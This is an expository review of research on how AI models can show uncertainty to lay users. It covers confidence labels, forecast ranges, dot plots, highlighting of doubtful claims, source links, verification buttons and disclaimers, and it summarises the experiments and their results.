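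Neither experiment compared how lay users responded to "high confidence" and "85%" on the same chatbot answers, so the choice between them has to rest partly on reasoning about the user's stakes. A number lets people set their own threshold. In the earlier example where a wrong answer cost $500, that threshold was 98%, and a "high" label covering everything above 80% would not help. But the number helps only if the assistant can reliably distinguish 98% from 90%, and a ten-point error would make it misleading.

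*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. It recommends numbers where people expect statistics. Elsewhere, it recommends categories or, if possible, a suggestion about what to do. "Check this dose with a pharmacist before you take it" is less ambiguous than "85%", and it can reflect how dangerous a mistake would be. Warren and colleagues tested a similar format that combined source icons with wording, and the version of the wording that expressed doubt told some readers to double-check. People rated this format highest for helping them evaluate the answer (3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble), but they had no opportunity to check it.

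## Ranges, frequencies and dot plots for forecasts

A confidence percentage suits a question that already has an answer, such as the usual starting dose of labetalol, which an assistant gets either right or wrong. But lay users also ask about the future, such as what their medical bills will be next year, what a pension fund will return or whether a drug will give them headaches. If the assistant predicts bills of $2,000, it will almost certainly be wrong by some amount, and the user would learn very little from "85% confident". The user needs to know how far from $2,000 the bills could end up.

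Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, describe pure doubt about knowledge as doubt over whether a single thing is true, which people attribute to missing information or expertise. The labetalol question is of this kind because a pharmacist can answer it in a minute, whereas nobody can look up next year's bills.

A single reply can involve both kinds of doubt, as in "I think this side effect is rare". Giving a number for each, as in "12% risk of headaches, 85% confidence", would probably confuse people, since the people Warren and colleagues interviewed already disagreed about what one percentage meant.

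Forecasts are also harder to check. If someone given a 12% chance of a headache gets one, that does not prove the forecast wrong, so a developer has to check many forecasts together. Of all the ranges labelled 80%, 80% should contain the true figure. As with confidence labels, calibration alone is not enough, because an assistant could pass this test by giving every user the same range, wide enough to cover 80% of the population.

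### One forecast in six formats

Suppose someone with $3,000 in savings asks an assistant about next year's medical bills. The assistant has a sound statistical forecast, in which half of similar people pay less than $2,000 and a few pay far more. The figures below come from a lognormal distribution with a median of $2,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The assistant could show this forecast in at least six ways.

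An *interval* gives two limits, as in "There is an 80% chance that your bills will be between $1,050 and $3,800." One person in ten pays less than the lower limit and one in ten pays more than the upper one. The interval doesn't give the chance that the bills will exceed $3,000. A reader who assumed that every amount inside it was equally likely would estimate that chance at 33%, but under the forecast it is 21%. The same forecast would look vaguer if the designer chose a 95% interval, which runs from $750 to $5,330.

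With a *frequency*, the assistant can answer the user's question directly: "Of 100 people like you, 21 will pay more than $3,000." But a frequency covers only one threshold, so the assistant has to know about the user's savings. An *icon array* shows the same frequency as a picture, here a grid of 100 small figures with 21 coloured in.

A *density curve* shows the whole forecast. It rises steeply from about $500, peaks near $1,560 and falls away in a long tail beyond $5,000. The chance of bills above $3,000 is the share of the area under the curve to the right of that point, and most people can't judge areas precisely. A *cumulative curve* shows these chances as heights, so the reader can find $3,000 on the bottom axis and read off the chance. In the version that shows the chance of exceeding each amount, the line falls from 92% at $1,000 to 50% at $2,000, 21% at $3,000 and 8% at $4,000.

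Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, introduced the *quantile dot plot* to show bus arrival times on phone screens. To make one with 20 dots, a program divides the forecast into 20 equally likely slices, places a dot at the middle of each, and stacks dots that fall close together. For the medical bills, the lowest dot lies at about $750 and the highest at about $5,330. Turned on its side, the plot looks like this:

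| Medical bills next year | Each dot is a 1-in-20 chance |
|---|---|
| $500–1,000 | ●● |
| $1,000–1,500 | ●●●● |
| $1,500–2,000 | ●●●● |
| $2,000–2,500 | ●●● |
| $2,500–3,000 | ●●● |
| $3,000–3,500 | ● |
| $3,500–4,000 | ● |
| $4,000–4,500 | ● |
| $4,500–5,000 | |
| $5,000–5,500 | ● |

Four of the 20 dots lie above $3,000, so the chance that the savings will fall short is 4 in 20, or 20%, close to the exact figure of 21%. A reader willing to run short one year in ten can ignore the 2 most expensive dots and set aside $4,000.

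The plot shows rare events poorly. The empty row makes bills between $4,500 and $5,000 look impossible, although they have a 2% chance. Bills above $5,500 also have a 2% chance, but the plot leaves them out. A side effect that harms one patient in 1,000 would not appear on a plot with 20 dots, so it needs a frequency or an icon array with a larger total.

### Frequencies and icon arrays in health

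The evidence for frequencies comes from research on how people reason about risk, not on AI. Kay and colleagues cite a study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which lay people were more likely to draw correct conclusions from counts such as "10 in 100" than from percentages. In a related study by the same researchers, more medical experts correctly estimated what a positive test result meant when they saw counts.

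An invented example shows why counts help. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease, so a positive result means about an 8% chance of disease. Many readers who saw only the percentages would put that chance at 90%. The counts show how many people are healthy to begin with, which is easy to forget when reading percentages.

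A review by Garcia-Retamero and Cokely of studies on visual aids for health risks, cited by Kay and colleagues, found that icon arrays made people's risk assessments more accurate. This is good evidence for using them when a patient asks an assistant about a known risk, provided that the assistant takes the number from a reliable source. The evidence that patients would then choose better treatments is weaker, because someone can understand a risk and still not know what to do about it.

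### Dot plots tested on bus passengers

Kay and colleagues tested how well people could read probabilities from different plots. Their 541 participants, 90% of whom already used a bus arrival app, answered questions such as how likely a bus was to arrive within 10 minutes. Each person used a density curve, a row of stripes, a plot with 20 dots and one with 100 dots, after a short tutorial on each.

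The 20-dot plot gave the most consistent estimates. When the correct answer was 50%, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Estimates from density curves were about 1.15 times as variable, so the improvement is only one or two percentage points. The 100-dot plot did no better than the density curve, probably because people stopped counting and judged the area instead. Participants were also more confident with 20 dots (81 out of 100, compared with 73 for the next best plot). Higher confidence went with smaller errors only with 20 dots, and the correlation was weak (−0.18).

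Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, then tested decisions. They recruited 408 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each decided up to 40 times when to go to a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 14 coins for each minute at a festival or back at home, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come and what they had earned. The researchers converted the coins into a cash bonus.

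Each participant used one type of display throughout. Some saw only one predicted time, while others saw text, an interval, a density curve, a cumulative curve or a dot plot with 20 or 50 dots. The researchers removed the effect of luck by scoring each decision on its average payoff over all possible arrivals, as a share of the best average payoff available.

By the last decision, people shown 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff (95% interval 95% to 98%), 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 points lower than in the other group. Cumulative curves did nearly as well as the dots and better than density curves and intervals, although designers have often thought cumulative curves too hard for the public and many consider the other two formats simpler.

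Written uncertainty gave mixed results, which matters for assistants that mostly reply in text. The text gave a time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would arrive at that time or later. People who saw the 60% or 99% version learned to decide fairly well, but those who saw the 85% version did little better than people with no uncertainty information. The middle value doing worst is odd, and some of this may be chance, since only a few dozen people saw each display. Still, a single stated probability can suit only some decisions, so an assistant that writes "probably under $3,800" has chosen a level of risk for the user.

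People needed practice to benefit from the dot plots. Decisions made with the best displays improved by about 5 points over the course of the experiment, while those made with only a predicted time barely improved. This suggests that dot plots gave little or no advantage at the first decision. Unlike a bus passenger, who can practise every day, someone who asks an assistant about the cost of a divorce may see only one such plot and never learn how the forecast turned out.

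People new to quantile dot plots also need some instruction. In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants unfamiliar with the plots found them fuzzier than density curves. In a second pilot, participants ranked the dot plots as more concrete than the curves after an explanation.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every forecast in the bus experiment had a different average arrival time. A perfectly rational person who knew all the possible forecasts could have identified the right one from its average alone, so a dot plot would have given them no extra information. The 5-point gain is therefore the value of presenting the information in a form that ordinary people can use.

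The bus forecasts came from a statistical model of real arrivals in Seattle, not from an AI assistant. They were also correct by design, because the program drew each simulated arrival from the distribution used to make the display. An assistant's forecast may be too narrow or made up, and a clear plot would then help people act on a wrong forecast.

Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which participants with a limited budget decided whether to salt roads before possible frost. People who saw probabilities made better decisions than people who saw only a predicted temperature, and better even than people who were told the best choice outright. Good advice to salt the roads will sometimes turn out to be unnecessary, and Kay and colleagues explain that people may begin to ignore it after a few such cases. The same could happen to an assistant that suggests calling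 a pharmacist if most of the calls prove unnecessary, so it seems wise to give the suggestion alongside the probability rather than in place of it.

### When an AI makes the forecast

There is less research on AI forecasts. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich and colleagues (2023) gave people predictions on three sets of data, including one about credit applicants in Germany. In their first experiment, participants made better decisions when they also saw how uncertain each prediction was. Their second experiment compared single probabilities with distributions, and a needle on a dial with a dot plot. They again found that showing uncertainty helped. They had carefully calibrated the uncertainty estimates beforehand, so the results show how much good estimates can help. The mostly disappointing results for confidence percentages came from other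 tasks, such as logic questions, where participants had trouble using the numbers.

Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) studied how lay people reason about an AI's uncertainty when it estimates house values. According to *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), the study's qualitative evidence indicates that showing uncertainty can move people from rules of thumb to more analytical thinking. Participants had to slow down to make sense of the uncertainty, and other researchers have since deliberately used uncertainty displays to slow people down. A range could plausibly help in this way, but careful thought does not guarantee a better estimate, especially from someone who knows little about house prices.

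*CURE2026*, the summary of a March 2026 workshop (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026), reports that researchers have not agreed on how to communicate uncertainty, and that lay users can struggle with both probabilities and charts.

### Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

A wide range can have two causes. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself, as when two similar houses sell for different prices because one attracted a keener buyer. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limits in the model, for example when its training data include very few luxury flats. More examples would reduce this uncertainty but would not make buyers more predictable.

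Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the model can observe. Holstein and colleagues count the effect of unrecorded features as aleatoric, since the model cannot distinguish it from random variation. If the data don't record damp, for example, the low prices of damp houses appear random, even though a buyer who had seen the cellar would expect them.

Holstein and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the cause of an AI's uncertainty matters to users. In the first, 80 Americans each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI and revised their estimates. The narrowest range extended 3% on either side of the AI's estimate, and the widest extended 90%. Half the participants learned that the width came from "data uncertainty" and half that it came from "knowledge uncertainty". All of them took a tutorial and had to pass a test on it to continue.

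The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has moved halfway, so the weight given to the AI's forecast is 0.5. Reliance fell as the ranges widened. It appeared to fall faster when the uncertainty came from the AI's limited knowledge, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

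People revised their first estimate much less if it already lay inside the AI's range, and a wide range is more likely to contain any guess. If the AI gives a range of $200,000 to $600,000, a user who guessed $250,000 may think the AI agrees, although its best estimate is $400,000. A range meant to express doubt can therefore make a poor guess look confirmed, which is a good reason to show the central estimate along with the limits.

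In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. One group saw only the range, while the other also saw a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance hardly differed between the groups (0.48 and 0.45). Among people who saw the ratings, average reliance fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The median weight when both were very high was zero, so at least half of those responses ignored the AI. Again, people reacted about equally to the two kinds.

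The separate ratings did seem to make people reject advice more often when either was high. This came from an exploratory analysis, and the result for epistemic uncertainty was borderline.

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) tested the same distinction, between randomness in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge, with 240 participants who used an AI's predictions of health insurance costs. Participants relied less on predictions that showed either kind of uncertainty than on predictions that showed none. In this study, randomness in the data reduced reliance more than gaps in the model's knowledge did. Participants were also slightly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful when it disclosed either kind. People may therefore welcome a range even when it leads them to follow the prediction less.

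Together, the three experiments are good evidence that people rely less on a forecast when it looks uncertain, but their results differ on which cause matters more.

### Was lower reliance better reliance?

Holstein and colleagues state that they did not examine whether people relied on the AI appropriately or made better estimates. The insurance results, which concern reliance and satisfaction, also do not show that anyone's estimate came closer to the true cost.

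Trust ratings can't settle the question either. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated maps of crime, housing and health as less trustworthy when blurred points marked the less reliable estimates. If those estimates were less reliable, people were right to trust the maps less.

The first house-price experiment allows a partial answer, because its design tied the AI's errors to the width of its ranges. The middle of each range was off by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, so a range of plus or minus 20% had a midpoint that was 15% too high or too low. Participants were therefore right to rely less on wider ranges. How much less depends on how good their own guesses were. If *a* is the typical error of the user's guess and *b* is the typical error of the AI's estimate, and the two errors are independent and have no consistent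 direction, the most accurate compromise gives the AI a weight of

*a*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²).

The table applies this to two hypothetical users.

| AI's range | AI's error | Best weight if the user is typically off by 30% | Best weight if the user is typically off by 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ±10% | 7.5% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| ±30% | 22.5% | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ±60% | 45% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| ±90% | 67.5% | 0.16 | 0.44 |

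Someone who knows the housing market should give little weight to an AI with a 60% range, but someone who knows almost nothing about it should still move most of the way towards the AI's estimate, since their own guess is worse. Under these assumptions, anyone whose own guesses can be wrong does best by giving the AI at least some weight. The median participant in the second experiment ignored the most uncertain advice completely, so many participants probably relied on it too little.

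The cause of the uncertainty should also affect what the user does next. If an assistant knows little about a rare disease, the patient should ask a specialist, who may know more. If medical bills vary widely even among similar people, a second adviser can't remove that variation, and the user would do better to keep a reserve or choose more generous insurance. Participants in the insurance experiment reduced their reliance on the AI more when the uncertainty came from randomness than when it came from a lack of knowledge, even though relying less on the AI usually helps less with randomness. Their choice would make sense only if they knew something relevant that was missing from the data.

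Holstein and colleagues suggest showing epistemic uncertainty alone when an unfamiliar case could be dangerous, such as a rare condition in a medical system, so that clinicians turn to other experts. Their results only weakly support this, because participants who had passed a test on the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty still reacted to both in much the same way. Most users of an assistant will have had no tutorial, so they may do better with a sentence that names the cause of the uncertainty and says what to do about it, such as "I have little information on this condition, so ask a specialist" or "Bills vary this much even among similar patients, so keep $4,000 aside if you can."

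## Marking the doubtful part of an answer and helping users check it

A sentence that says what is uncertain works well for a forecast of one figure. But an answer about a medicine may make ten claims, on matters such as the dose, side effects and foods to avoid, and perhaps only one of them is doubtful. One confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which claim that is.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, nine with a 99% chance of being right and one with a 60% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.99⁹ × 0.6, or 55%. For an answer with ten claims at 94% each, it is 54%. Checking the doubtful claim in the first answer raises the figure to 91%. Checking any one claim in the second raises it only to 57%, so the user needs a better source for the whole answer. A single label of about 55% would fit both answers, so users could not tell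 from it whether checking one claim would help much. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to score short stretches of text, similarly argues that a score for the whole answer forces an all-or-nothing decision, while scores for its parts allow targeted checks.

### How programs produce the marks

In their medical experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of marking on the same answers.

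For *word-level* marks, a program reads the probability of each token as the model writes. If a word consists of several tokens, the program averages their log probabilities, and the uncertainty of the word is

1 − exp(average log probability).

If a word's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their geometric mean is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%. The more uncertain a word was, the darker the red background participants saw behind it. They could point at a word to see its percentage, or set a threshold to hide the fainter highlights. As with other uses of token probabilities, a red background may only reflect the model's uncertainty about phrasing.

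The program marked *reasoning steps* by prompting the model to split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and to give each an uncertainty between 0% and 100%. The numbers were then adjusted somewhat, and participants saw the claim and arguments as a diagram of linked boxes. For the *whole-answer* mark, the model produced one number, which appeared as a red bar.

### Marks that changed behaviour but not accuracy

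The main argument for marking doubtful parts is that users will check the parts that most need it. The table shows the results of the medical experiment. An asterisk means that a group differed significantly from the group given plain answers.

| Measure | Plain answers | Whole-answer score | Reasoning steps | Tinted words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
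| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Clicked a link in the answer | 55.7% | | 31.8%* | |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | | 24.7%* | |
| Said they relied on the AI | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

No format made people more accurate. The tinted words raised agreement but did not significantly change clicks or searches. The effect on agreement could be small, since the 95% intervals for the two groups overlap (63% to 72% with plain answers, 68% to 78% with tints). A few red words may have made the rest of the answer look safe, which Villavicencio and colleagues call "local reassurance", but they did not test this explanation. Some participants said the tints guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise".

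The diagram of reasoning steps is the clearest case of a marking that some users treated as a substitute for checking. Of the 48 people who saw it, 12 said afterwards that they had not verified the answers despite seeing the scores, compared with 5 in the group that saw a single score and 4 in the group that saw tints. One explained that the AI had summarised all the key information. Yet these participants did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that they used the scored arguments as an internal check instead of consulting an outside source.

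People did aim their remaining searches more at wrong answers. Those with the diagram searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, and those with a single score reported searching for 51% and 40%. The gap was significant only in these two groups. This hints that both displays helped people choose what to check, but it doesn't prove that these groups differed from the other two. The better-aimed searches did not lead to better decisions. People with the diagram accepted 52% of the wrong answers, the same share as people with plain answers.

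The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for confidence in the AI. In the main analysis, shown in the table, the groups did not differ significantly. In a later exploratory analysis, confidence was lowest with plain answers (3.24) and highest with reasoning steps (3.52), and the paper concludes from this that the diagram made people more confident in the AI. That conclusion is unreliable because those two groups were in the opposite order in the main analysis.

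The formats also differed in how they estimated uncertainty, with the tints based on token probabilities and the other marks on numbers that the model stated. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as true to current practice, and they compared the displays to remove obvious conflicts between them. But the experiment can't show whether tints raised agreement because they marked words or because token probabilities marked the wrong words. Comparing the single score with the diagram avoids this problem, because both used stated numbers. Participants reported using links less with the diagram, but the diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments, which may have made it more convincing.

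### Earlier experiments with highlighting

Marking the doubtful part of an answer has led to more checking in other settings. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, first had 90 people use either a search engine or a language model to compare pairs of large cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. For one pair, the model tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On that pair, 93% of participants using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model. Nobody who saw the suspiciously small figure asked about it again.

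In a second experiment, 120 people did three such comparisons with GPT-3 (2020). One group saw plain text. The second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and the third also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the pair the model got wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red marks and 58% with red and green.

The improvement came mostly from people who asked again. Among those who had put the full comparison into their first question, 5 of 24 people with coloured marks asked a meaningful follow-up when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was wrong. With plain text, 2 of 19 did so in each case. This is good evidence that a mark can direct checking. But Spatharioti and colleagues made sure the red marks fell on wrong figures, and gave the model the correct measurements for every question after the first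 on that pair. People who asked again therefore got correct measurements, whereas an ordinary assistant may repeat its mistake.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found instead that highlighting reduced checking. They showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, answers from Google's AI search to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Marking low-certainty text in orange lowered trust in the answers. Also marking high-certainty text in green reduced the loss of trust but did not remove it. People who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answer.

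The two experiments gave people different reasons to care whether the answer was right. People choosing between two cars needed the right figure and would ask again, while people who only had to rate a paragraph could distrust it and move on. A patient who has to take a drug tonight is more like the car buyers, but can also give up on the assistant.

Other results are mixed too. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In another study they cite, colouring text by how factual it was raised trust and made answers easier to validate. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, noted that designers had no guidelines on whether to mark the correct parts, the incorrect parts or both, or whether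 to mark words, phrases or whole answers.

Highlighting can also show which facts support an answer, but it may then persuade people instead of warning them. *HoT* (2025) describes such a method and the worry that it could fool users into accepting wrong answers. As a remedy, a second model rated each highlight. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones, but it still gave high ratings to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers.

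### Choosing what to check in a long answer

Long answers make the choice harder because nobody will check every sentence. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long answers and point out whatever seemed doubtful. Exact dates, numbers and names often made the readers suspicious, as did vague passages and sentences that contradicted each other. The readers deliberately ignored some doubts when a detail did not matter or would take too long to check.

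U-Lens, the program built on these observations, picks out words, sentences and passages, along with pairs of statements that may conflict. A small statistical model estimates how likely each word, sentence or passage is to be supported by evidence. The researchers fitted the model to judgments that an AI with web search had made about 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers. The program then lists the doubtful pieces in order of priority, each with a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

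Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed one long answer with U-Lens and another with only a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence. Both displays used the same statistical model, so this comparison separates the effect of the display from the quality of the signal better than the medical experiment did. Participants could make five checks, for example on Wikipedia or by asking another model, before passing the text to an imagined teammate.

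| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences were significant except the one in correct verdicts. With U-Lens, almost every check was of a real error, but only 72.5% of verdicts were correct. People therefore failed to reach the right verdict on about one in four of the errors the program had pointed to, so directing people to an error is evidently easier than getting them to recognise it.

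The texts were also full of mistakes, since they came from Qwen3-8B, the small open model, and Mei and colleagues left out nearly flawless ones. A better assistant makes fewer errors, so more of the marked passages would be right and users would check more passages needlessly. Because every participant saw some kind of marking, the experiment doesn't show whether U-Lens is better than no marking.

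Several participants said that they read the unmarked text less carefully. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that". *SpanUQ* warns that readers may reasonably assume that a program has checked whatever it left unmarked. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, two of them wrong, and the program marks five claims, including one of the errors. A user who checks those five will find that error, but the other remains among the 15 unmarked claims. The chance that an unmarked claim is wrong has fallen only from 10% to about 7%, and the user may now treat it as zero. The missed errors are also likely to be the ones that the model makes most consistently.

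### Links that few people open

The usual way to make answers easier to check is to add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 Americans in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They used 12 yes-or-no trivia questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant answered eight with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong on half of them. The assistant's answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

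| Correct final answers | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases. When the AI was wrong, links alone worked best, 8.7 points ahead of links with an explanation, but when it was right they were 6.5 points behind. By these figures, an assistant that is right more than about 57% of the time should give both links and an explanation, even though the explanation makes its errors more convincing.

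Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked one on every question that had links. When answers came without an explanation, participants opened a link for 28% of them, whether the answer was right or wrong. Nothing, including the links, indicated which answers needed checking. Participants seemed to click slightly less when there was an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

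Contradictions were a better warning. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People answered correctly 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it was wrong but consistent. This result comes from only three questions, and the contradictions were simple enough for a lay reader to notice. Kim and colleagues suggest that programs could detect and highlight such contradictions. Readers can confirm a contradiction without leaving the page, which they can't do with a confidence score.

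Links can also reassure people who never open them. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect varied by subject and was not significant for questions about vaccines or healthcare. But participants clicked more and spent more time when an answer had references, so the links also encouraged some checking.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared how people use the references in several current chatbots. Participants used references most with ChatGPT, pointing at them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still high, even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

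### Buttons and real conversations

Pressing a verification button takes less effort than reading a page of text. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try a supposed health assistant that gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to press a verification button to continue, some could choose whether to press it, and some saw neither the icon nor the button.

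*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust in the assistant. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half did so when they had the choice. Those who chose to press it may have been warier from the start. The assistant also gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether people would still trust a correct answer after checking it. It does show that many people will check a health claim when it takes one click, far more than opened links in the trivia experiment.

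In real conversations, assistants often don't give users a link to check. Biswas and Lin found that assistants appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers they studied, but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Their detection program miscounts some phrases, and the released records may have lost some links. Even after correcting for the program's false alarms, appeals to authority were about 16 times as common as web addresses. A tenant who reads "according to the official guidance" has to find out which document the assistant means before checking it.

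Hedges were only weakly linked to what users did next. After a hedge, the odds that a user asked for support rather than accepting the answer were 10% higher, and the odds that a user disputed it were 4% higher. If 10 in 100 users would ask for support without a hedge, about 11 in 100 would ask after one. The pattern was clearer in technical help, where users asked for support more often after a hedge and disputed the answer less often. These findings come from records, not an experiment, so the hedge may not be the cause. Assistants may hedge more on questions that users would have queried anyway.

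How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five answers that could have been questioned, users questioned more than 70% of those answers. A hedge may therefore matter less than whether the user came to the conversation ready to argue. When users did ask for support for a claim, they asked the assistant that had made it, as some trusting participants did in *The Decision to Verify*. An assistant that makes the same error every time is likely to confirm that error when asked.

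### What a well-placed mark could achieve

The trivia experiment gives a rough estimate of how much better marking could help. When the AI was wrong and provided links, participants opened one a quarter of the time. They answered correctly in 37% of those cases, compared with 24% when they left the links closed. If a perfect mark had led everyone to open a link on every wrong answer, and opening it had helped them as much as it seems to have helped the people who did, accuracy when the AI was wrong would have risen from 27% to 37%. Nearly two thirds of the participants would still have followed the error.

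Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because people who click are likely to be more careful in other ways. By these figures, people who opened a link caught about one in six wrong answers because of it, well below the one in three that made checking worthwhile in the earlier example. Each link led to a whole web page, and people who clicked spent only about two minutes on the question in total, so many of them may not have found the relevant sentence. In the car experiment, by contrast, the check returned the right figure in seconds, and accuracy doubled.

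Uncertainty marks can help by directing users' checks, but most of the benefit depends on what users find when they check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a way to give them better information at that point. Its chatbot answers questions about data, and each claim has a citation that opens a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind it. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the program code. The experiments measured ratings rather than decisions, but the citations moved ratings in the right direction for both correct and incorrect claims, which few of the other formats did.

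An assistant could do something similar for a drug dose by marking the figure and showing the official leaflet's sentence on dosage next to it. A patient who sees "500 mg" beside a sentence that gives "100 mg" can tell that something is wrong without understanding a confidence score.

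## Disclaimers, refusals and clarifying questions

Showing the leaflet's sentence next to a dose works only if the assistant can find the right leaflet. If it can't, or if its maker doesn't want to take the risk, the assistant can use a simpler message, such as a disclaimer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

A *standing notice* is a fixed line, such as "AI can make mistakes", that appears with every conversation. A *disclaimer* applies to a single answer, as in "I'm not a doctor". A *referral* sends the user to someone else, usually a professional, with or without an answer. In a *refusal*, the assistant gives no answer. With a *clarifying question*, the assistant asks for a missing fact before answering, such as a child's weight for a dose of paracetamol. Only a clarifying question can improve the answer, since the other messages can at most change what the user does next.

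### A notice that never varies

A disclaimer that never varies, like a hedge on every answer, can't show users which answers to doubt. Because the disclaimer is the same for right and wrong answers, its AUC is exactly 0.5, the same as chance.

A fixed notice could still correct an inflated opinion of the assistant. Suppose a user in the worked example thinks that 95% of the assistant's answers are right. If each error costs $50 and each check costs $10, this user follows every answer and loses $1,500. If the notice lowered the user's estimate to the true 70%, the user would check every answer and pay $1,000. But "can make mistakes" is also true of an assistant that errs once in a thousand answers, so the notice gives the user no reason to settle on 70%. Most users in the YouGov survey had also recently received an answer they thought was wrong, so the notice would add little to what they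 already know.

Some evidence suggests that a constant reminder can make people more careful. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 tutor to students in a Canadian university database course, 199 of whom completed the assignment. For half the students, every reply ended with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." The students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor often misled them, and scores fell after the revision by an average of 0.14 marks out of 1 without the reminder and 0.05 with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Students who saw the reminder also wrote slightly longer messages (an average of 26 words, compared with 22), but their trust in the tutor did not differ significantly from that of the other students.

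Anything that made students rely less on the tutor would have helped on a question where it did more harm than good. If the tutor had been good, the same reminder might have lowered their marks. It was also unusually easy for these students to act on a reminder because they could check the tutor's answers against lecture slides, whereas a patient with a question about a drug may have only the leaflet.

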